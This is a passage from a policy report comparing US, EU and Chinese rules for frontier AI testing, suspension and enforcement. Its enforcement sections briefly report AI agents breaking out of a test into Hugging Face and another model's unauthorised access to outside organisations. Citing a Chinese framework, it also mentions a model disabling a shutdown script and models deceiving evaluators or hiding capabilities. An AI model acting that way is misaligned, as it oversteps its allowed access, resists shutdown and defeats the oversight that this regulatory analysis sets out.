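Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would let an official suspend a model. The commerce secretary could halt or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending.

The secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency, the secretary could issue the order first. If the secretary served an order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. If the developer used all ten days, the secretary would have to decide by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April, so the secretary could have as little as five days after the decision deadline to replace it with a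 final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

Developers would have reason to worry about the first 45 days, because no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. A mistaken order could therefore ruin a launch before any judge looked at the evidence. But if a court could freeze the order on the first day, the order would be useless against a fast-moving danger.

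The standard is also high. It requires a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A test showing that a model made ordinary hackers somewhat more effective would not meet it. The power would therefore apply only in extreme cases, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model after most test results that raised concern.

Under the FRONTIER Act, this procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would also cover measures that merely have the effect of a restriction, so it might apply to informal pressure like the request that delayed GPT-5.6. But a president could avoid it by giving another reason, such as espionage or trade. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Homeland Security Department,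 according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. If Congress passed both bills, the department could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only if the AI Kill Switch Act expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's procedure.

The compute threshold leaves a further gap, because the emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models it released that year fell below that figure. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. Under the bill, the under secretary must take better algorithms into account, but these are a reason to lower the threshold. That is the change most likely to be needed, and it would require a new act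 of Congress.

### What would happen to the state laws

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the three state laws as targets of the bill's pre-emption clause. The clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, but leaves states free to legislate on matters such as child safety and their own purchases of AI. It is much narrower than the June draft, but it has no end date, while the June freeze would have lasted three years. According to Trahan's office, the narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, also welcomed the narrower clause, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

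States could not enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. This wording could lead to a lawsuit, because California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new.

If the clause does cover existing laws, it would take effect before the federal duties meant to replace them. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and until it did, a company might have no duty to report to California and no federal office to report to. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The duty to hire an IVO would begin up to a year after officials licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, which might take a long time. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one was working.

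*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, also points out that the FRONTIER Act has no protections for whistleblowers, while the June draft had strong ones across the industry. An employee could report an incident to the government confidentially, but the bill would not prevent the company from firing them.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

The bills by Obernolte and Trahan rely on private assessors, while a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the government do the testing. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has secure computers and staff with clearances. It would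 have only 90 days to set up the programme, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles on 7 October that went beyond her earlier support for voluntary standards. Under these principles, NIST would set safety standards, government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The principles leave penalties for later negotiation and do not settle who could stop a release.

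They may matter more after the November elections, which WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) says many have called a "blue tidal wave". Senate Majority Leader John Thune is working on a separate AI bill, and Cantwell has not been involved in negotiating it.

### A compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI proposed its own plan on 2 June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) goes through the plan clause by clause in a mark-up with the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology.

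OpenAI proposes that the NIST centre, once it has enough staff and expertise, should test the most capable models before release. The centre would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. The law would also set the centre a deadline, and if the centre missed it for lack of people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

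Khan considers a test on these terms a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" that could not stop a release. The arrangement has some merit, since bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough to make a company fix most faults, and no single official could suppress a product. Khan accepts this for most risks but not for the worst, because neither a published warning nor a lawsuit can undo a biological attack.

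The deadline creates a separate problem because the duty is weakest when testers are busiest and most likely to finish late. OpenAI's plan would partly address this by barring federal agencies from using untested frontier models, which would give developers with government contracts a reason to wait for a late result. Companies that sell only to private customers would not have this incentive.

An example with invented figures shows how quickly a testing centre can miss a deadline. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, evenly spaced, one team needs six weeks to test a model, and the legal deadline is eight working weeks after submission. Testing all 30 models takes 30 × 6 = 180 team-weeks a year. If each team works 45 weeks a year, the centre needs 180 ÷ 45 = 4 teams.

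With four teams, every test finishes on time. With three teams taking models in order, only six of the year's 30 models get a result before the developer may ship, even though the centre has 135 team-weeks, three-quarters of what it needs. A new model arrives every week and a half, but the centre can start a test only every two weeks on average, so the queue keeps growing. The seventh model waits three weeks for a team, so its test ends a week after the deadline, and every later test is also late.

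The centre could do better by skipping any model it could not finish testing in time. Three teams could then test 24 of the 30 models on time, leaving six untested. But someone would have to choose which models to skip before knowing what those models could do.

Four teams would also struggle if launches came in clusters, as they often do. If six models arrived in the same week, four tests would finish after six weeks and the other two after twelve. The centre would need six teams to meet every deadline, and Congress would have to fund them even though they would be idle for a third of the year.

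Khan suggests matching the centre's funding to the number of tests, or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. An extension helps with a temporary rush but does not make up for a permanent shortage of staff. In our example, three teams would still be too few, so a four-week extension would only postpone the first missed deadline from the seventh model to the sixteenth.

H.R. 9363 would allow up to 15 specially paid experts, enough for three teams if each needed five of them. By Khan's reading, the June draft implied about $100 million a year for the centre, five times as much as H.R. 9363, but the main difficulty would still be hiring experts whom AI companies also want.

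Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, as in aviation safety. A veto would solve the problem of findings that cannot stop a release, but Congress would still have to decide what happens when testers miss a deadline. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal, a shortage of testers would hold back safe models as well as dangerous ones.

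### Government testers or private assessors

Governments often license private inspectors because there is too much to inspect. FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services, uses them for this reason. Khan points out that this reason is weak when only about five companies build frontier models. A government team could start sooner than a new private industry, would not take fees from the companies it judged, and could work more easily with classified knowledge of weapons.

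Private assessors are also less independent because there are so few developers. An assessor with two of the five as clients would lose half its business if one left. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office monitor this risk by reporting every year on the assessors' market and independence.

One argument for private assessors is that the government has difficulty hiring. Another is that private bodies can specialise. An aide to Cantwell told Roll Call that testing whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The number of tests may also grow much faster than the number of companies, because developers keep updating their models and using unreleased ones internally.

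Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would have the government do the checking at first, because no independent private market exists yet, and gradually hand the work to approved private assessors if a healthy market developed. The government would always keep the authority to act if the assessors failed. This seems the more sensible order, because a government that has done the tests itself can tell whether a private assessor is doing them badly. That skill would be hard to build after years of only reading reports.

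The bills mostly treat testing as one job, but Congress could divide it. On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the US securities regulator supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar idea.

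Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, propose a mixed design in response. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so they know both federal agencies from the inside. They would separate three functions and fund them differently:

- **Specifications.** A neutral body would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, with no money from AI companies.
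- **Infrastructure.** The companies would pay for shared testing tools, so that different evaluators' results were comparable.
- **Evaluation.** Public-interest institutions would test the models, for example by pairing RAND's experience of classified research with a civil rights organisation.

The proposal compares companies that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Industry money would not fund the work of defining safety, where it could do the most lasting harm. Companies would also have to commit both money and model access, including access to models they use only internally, for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

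A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence to improve the tests but would not write them. The evaluators would publish unclassified ratings, give the developer a confidential report and keep the most dangerous details classified. This would be more open than the NSA's present system.

This design deals well with skill, access and independence, but Nguyen and colleagues do not specify who would act on a bad rating. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer would eventually have to submit its model for testing before selling it in the United States, but this requirement alone would not stop the developer from selling a model that failed.

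## European Union: a regulator with power over models

The AI Act of 2024 already lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to a frontier model, test it and, if it fails, tell the developer to take it off the European market. A developer that refuses risks a large fine.

The Commission does this work through its AI Office, which opened in 2024. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Unlike Britain's experienced tester, which has no legal powers, the EU's regulator has strong ones, but its technical staff is small and it has only four months' practice in using those powers.

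### Which models the rules cover

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission defines this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this class. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. A company that learns in early March that a training run will cross the threshold in June should therefore notify the Commission in March.

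With the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers. An annex to the act lists the criteria, which include the model's test results, autonomy, available tools and number of users. A developer that disagrees must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons.

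The main weakness of compute thresholds is that they miss efficient models. The Commission can address this by designating such models, a power California's officials lack. It can also change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. But the Commission's officials have to notice a small, capable model before they can designate it, so designation depends on their technical knowledge.

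### What developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material it used for training. A developer whose model has systemic risk must also:

- test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

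These four duties also cover open-weight models, which the White House left out of its framework. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The last two do not appear in the American state laws.

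The act does not require the Commission's approval before a model is released. CSIS points out that it does not require an outside evaluation either. Any duty to use outside evaluators comes from a separate document, the Code of Practice.

### The Code of Practice

An instruction to "assess and mitigate" risk does not specify which tests to run or when to stop, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk.

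Signing the code of practice is voluntary. The first signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show the AI Office by other means that it meets them.

Signatories write a safety framework, as in California, and then send the AI Office a report on each model. The report must contain:

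- a description of the model, its abilities and its expected uses;
- the developer's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, including the safety margin and the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold;
- the results of its risk assessment and tests, with samples of what the model was asked and how it answered;
- the safeguards and security measures;
- any reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none.

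The second item is probably the most useful to a regulator. Suppose a developer writes that a model is acceptable because it cannot break into a well-defended network without help. If someone shows six months later that it can, officials can hold the developer to its own reasoning.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but in some cases the developer can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to submit the full one. The office may therefore still be reading the report when Europeans are already using the model.

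Developers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the office has little power over the definitions it enforces. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to present these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, so that people could compare them without the EU dictating them. This would help officials compare two reports that use the same word differently, but it would not make either company more cautious.

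The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the code's commitment on who inside a company answers for risk, and includes a checklist. A signatory must assign four jobs: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is done properly. If the people in these roles are named, an official who doubts a report at least knows whom to question.

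### When a developer can skip outside evaluators

Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The Code allows two exceptions.

The first applies to a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. This makes sense for a small update, because repeating every test would take up the time of scarce evaluators. But the developer makes the comparison, and it has an interest in launching the model.

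The second exception applies when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any. The Code suggests that one way to search is a public call open for 20 working days. A developer that uses this exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. With so few evaluators in the field, searches will often fail, and a developer could cause its own search to fail by offering poor terms.

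The Code sets stricter standards for the quality of tests. Under it, at least 20 working days is a sign of adequate time for most evaluations, and evaluators should have suitable access to the model. A two-day test of a model that refused most questions would look weak by these standards, although it might satisfy an American state law.

### The missing standards

The Code partly substitutes for harmonised technical standards, which do not exist yet. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until a standard appears, a developer can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but with less certainty because the Code does not carry that presumption.

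Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, through a joint committee. The subjects include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. The drafts do not explain how to test whether a frontier model could help someone develop a biological weapon.

The Commission had asked for the drafts by April 2025, but they were still late in July 2026. That month, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave the delay as one reason compliance was harder than expected. The EU then postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

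The model rules kept their original date because the Code was ready. A lasting standard for frontier testing would be hard to write, since AISI has had to redesign its own tests within months. Without one, a developer and the AI Office can disagree in good faith about whether a test was good enough, with no agreed method to settle the matter.

### From an alert to a recall

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model through a "qualified alert". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve two years and may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU country or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

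A case that began with the panel and went all the way would run as follows:

1. The panel sends the AI Office an alert, explaining why it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. A majority of members must support it, which means 31 if all 60 seats are full.
2. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to start an inquiry or close the matter, under the European Commission's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).
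3. The Commission demands documents and other information from the developer.
4. The office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It then evaluates the model itself or through experts whom the Commission appoints.
5. If the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission requests safeguards. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
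6. The Commission requests that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
7. If the developer does not comply, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, allows at least 21 days for a reply and then imposes a fine.

Officials can start at the third step without an alert, and need not follow the later steps in this order. The European Commission's *Article 93* does not require an evaluation before a recall, though a court would expect good evidence. The Commission can go from a finding to a recall, but no result obliges it to. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" use its powers in response to an alert, and the same word appears at each later stage.

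The word "request" understates the EU's power, because a developer that ignores a request for information, access or a recall can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage is the higher figure for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum for a first violation in California, New York or Illinois is $1 million. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

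The Commission has few deadlines apart from the two weeks for an alert, so a full evaluation could last for months while the model stayed on sale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides interim measures for emergencies. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a violation seems likely at first sight.

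This power is the closest the EU comes to a veto before release, but a court might strike it down. The Commission created it in its own implementing rules, and it does not appear in Articles 91 to 93 of the act. A developer could argue that only Parliament and the member states had the authority to create it.

### What an evaluator could see

The same implementing rules give EU evaluators better access in law than AISI gets by agreement. *Article 92* of the act mentions access through a software interface, other technical means and source code. The rules add the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. Evaluators can be given all the access the developer's employees have, and more.

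The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information beyond the standard reports if officials need it to judge whether a developer is complying. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make such a demand, but a third of its members must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. Panel members have no separate right to access a model, so they may have to write an alert largely from public information. They are also paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so a member who initiates an alert may be working unpaid.

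*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the scientific panel's alerts during the year before the enforcement powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of that year.

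### The first four months of enforcement

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's powers began. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI had signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but no one could yet fine a developer for reporting late.

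The AI Office soon used its new powers. Mätzler, who represents some of the recipients, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative, but in the requests it assumed that companies had used the grace period to prepare. Forkast dates the requests to 29 August and reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It reports no fines in the first 32 days.

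On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was high time for developers "to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

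In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links these requests to the Hugging Face hack and to an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. It is unclear whether Virkkunen was referring to the August requests or later ones.

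Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. The main difficulty is probably an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes agents attacking another company's live systems. One of the models involved was also OpenAI's flagship, Sol, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. OpenAI had begun offering GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June, so the exemption may not have covered that model.

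If the courts accepted the companies' reading, the EU could recall a model from its customers but could do little about an accident inside the company that built it.

### What the amending law changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, left the Commission's powers over models in place. While the bill was under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that postponing the high-risk rules would not directly affect those powers.

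The law also gave the AI Office more to supervise. A model is the trained network, such as GPT-5.6, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot. The office now has sole charge of most systems made by the model's developer or another company in the same corporate group. It also oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some sectors and most other systems.

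For these products, the office has the powers of a market inspector, including on-site inspections and penalties that continue until a company complies. The articles on models do not provide for on-site inspections, so an official could have a clearer right to enter a company's offices to inspect its chatbot than to inspect the more dangerous model it runs on.

The amending law also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans have been in force since 2 December 2026, and enforcing them will compete for staff with the supervision of frontier models. The law's preamble calls on the Commission to give the office adequate money, equipment and permanent technical staff, but leaves the amounts to the normal budget process.

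### Authority without enough expertise?

Critics argue that the AI Office has too few staff to use its powers. Stan counted 36 people at the end of July in the unit that evaluates frontier models. AISI, which does no enforcement, has more than 100 technical staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people across the safety and compliance units, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare cites, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

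Hiring has been slow as well. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. The Commission announced Alessandro Abate of Oxford University as the adviser in the summer of 2026.

The EU's staff rules make it harder for the AI Office to hire experts. They fix pay by grade, so the office cannot raise an offer to compete for a researcher as a company could, and they normally limit jobs to EU citizens, which excludes most of the experienced people in London and San Francisco. Many posts are also temporary. In 2025 the office put out a tender for outside help with evaluations, worth about €9 million, or roughly what AISI spends in six weeks. It covered five areas of risk and a tool for testing agents.

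Virkkunen replied to a Polish member of the European Parliament on the Commission's behalf before the enforcement powers began. The AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission department that includes the office. Virkkunen said that from August developers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

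The Commission is in a stronger position than its headcount suggests. The safety unit's early recruits included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. The office can also require developers to do much of the testing and explain it, which AISI cannot. A small team with employee-level access to a model may learn more in a week than a large team that can only send it questions.

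The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but the best candidates may have conflicts of interest. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors usually get access to models through such contracts. The rules do not automatically exclude experts who have had one, so the Commission will have to choose between experience and independence from the industry. A developer can object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent enough.

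The critics seem right about testing but less so about the office as a whole. Seventy people can read safety reports, compare them and find the gaps, and the August requests suggest that they are doing so. Testing several frontier models a year to AISI's standard is much harder for a safety unit of about 40 people who must also read reports and question companies. The office has not yet published an evaluation of its own, so outsiders cannot judge how well it would do one.

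Political pressure could also affect enforcement, because the AI Office is part of a Commission department, not an independent agency, and the Commission also has to negotiate with Washington and attract investment in AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules despite American opposition to international regulation. Recalling a leading American model would test that commitment, even if the technical case were strong.

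### Models that Europe could not see

The Commission's main leverage over a developer is access to the European market, so its position is weakest when a company has not launched a model there. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model to selected partners in June 2026. According to CSIS, the American export controls of 12 June blocked access to Mythos for people who were not American citizens. While the controls applied, Anthropic would have broken American law by showing the model to most European officials.

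ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), and then began testing it. Brussels negotiated the access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), although the Commission had held its new powers for more than a month by then.

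It may have had little choice. The act covers developers that place a model on the EU market, and a company could argue that an early release to a few approved organisations, mostly abroad, does not count as placing it on the market. ENISA has no enforcement powers under the act. Its tests could help protect European networks, but they were not an evaluation under Article 92 and carried no legal consequences for Anthropic. When reporters asked in September which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, the Commission would not say, according to KIberblick.

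Strict enforcement could lead developers to launch in Europe last, as compulsory testing could in Britain. Europeans would still be exposed in the meantime, because an attacker elsewhere could use the model against a hospital in Lyon.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the frontier laboratories, as Martino Lena notes. The teams could see models long before a European launch, but American companies would have to agree, and the US government might object. The EU has also backed a plan by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation between national testing institutes, some of which may see a new American model before Brussels does.

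## China: registration, technical standards and state-linked laboratories

In China, a company needs state clearance before it can offer a general chatbot to the public. Neither the EU nor the US has a similar formal requirement. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, grants clearance after reviewing the company's own tests, which mostly cover the model's outputs and training data. To address the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, China so far has advisory frameworks and a few laboratories that publish test results.

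### Registering a chatbot

The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any general chatbot.

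A company that wants to launch a generative AI service first tests the model, or hires someone to do so, and writes up the results. It then sends the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) the assessment, the terms of service, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Provincial officials check the file, try out the model and pass the application to Beijing. If the national office approves, it adds the service to a public register and the company can launch. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. A firm that only builds an app on someone else's registered model follows a simpler local procedure.

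Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, a 2026 analysis, describes registration as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI in China. The CAC gets technical help from bodies such as CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. It also keeps some power after a service launches. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, and officials can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation.

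The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore run a powerful model internally for months without registering it. It could also argue that uploading a model's weights to a foreign website does not count as offering a public service in China.

### What the tests check

The technical requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but it is close to binding because a company that ignored it would struggle to register. The standard developed from a 2024 document by the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body that works under the CAC's guidance.

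The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions. Evaluators draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

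A second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Evaluators draw at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent. A third bank contains harmless questions, of which the model may refuse no more than 5 percent. Without this test, a developer could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything. Developers also may not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

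All these tests examine the model with its safeguards on. Under the Chinese standard, evaluators check that the model refuses to discuss forbidden subjects, so a model able to break into a company's network could pass if its refusals were reliable. When AISI tests a model for cyber risk, by contrast, it has the filters switched off to find out what the model can do.

This emphasis reflects the government's desire to control politically sensitive content. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that such control has been the main force behind China's binding AI regulations. Newer state projects broaden the tests somewhat, but not always to cover severe risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark aimed at problems such as data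 leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

### Grading risk by use

TC260 deals with severe risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has revised every September since 2024. It released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Research and the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so the regulator was heavily involved. Companies also take part, and Sheehan and Singer found that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0.

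TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of models that acquire system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities. It cites reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script to continue its task, and of models that broke out of a test environment and into real external systems to improve their scores. The second description fits the Hugging Face hack, although the passage names no company. The preface adds that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads.

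TC260 grades risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Version 2.0 of its framework had five levels, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A model that answers questions for a small shop would rank far below the same model running part of a power grid.

That is sensible for products, because the harm from a mistake depends a great deal on the setting. It works less well for a new frontier model before deployment, because the model has no setting or users yet. Two of the three factors are therefore missing when officials would need to decide about its release. The capability thresholds in Western safety frameworks, whatever their faults, can be applied at that point.

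The framework is advisory, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. It could lead to formal standards fairly quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grading ten days after version 2.0. TC260 has since drafted a standard for classifying the security of AI applications, which China Briefing describes as part of a series of rules that began in 2021.

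Officials admit that testing has fallen behind. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same article, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research says that companies are meant to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to re-check some of them. American proposals for licensed private assessors divide the work in a similar way, but the Chinese regulator already controls registration and could refuse it after a bad result.

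### An association that does not test

Other governments looking for a Chinese equivalent of AISI usually find the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Asia Society describes it as a network of existing institutions. Its members include a Tsinghua University institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies connected to the industry ministry. Its backers include senior figures such as Turing Award winner Andrew Yao.

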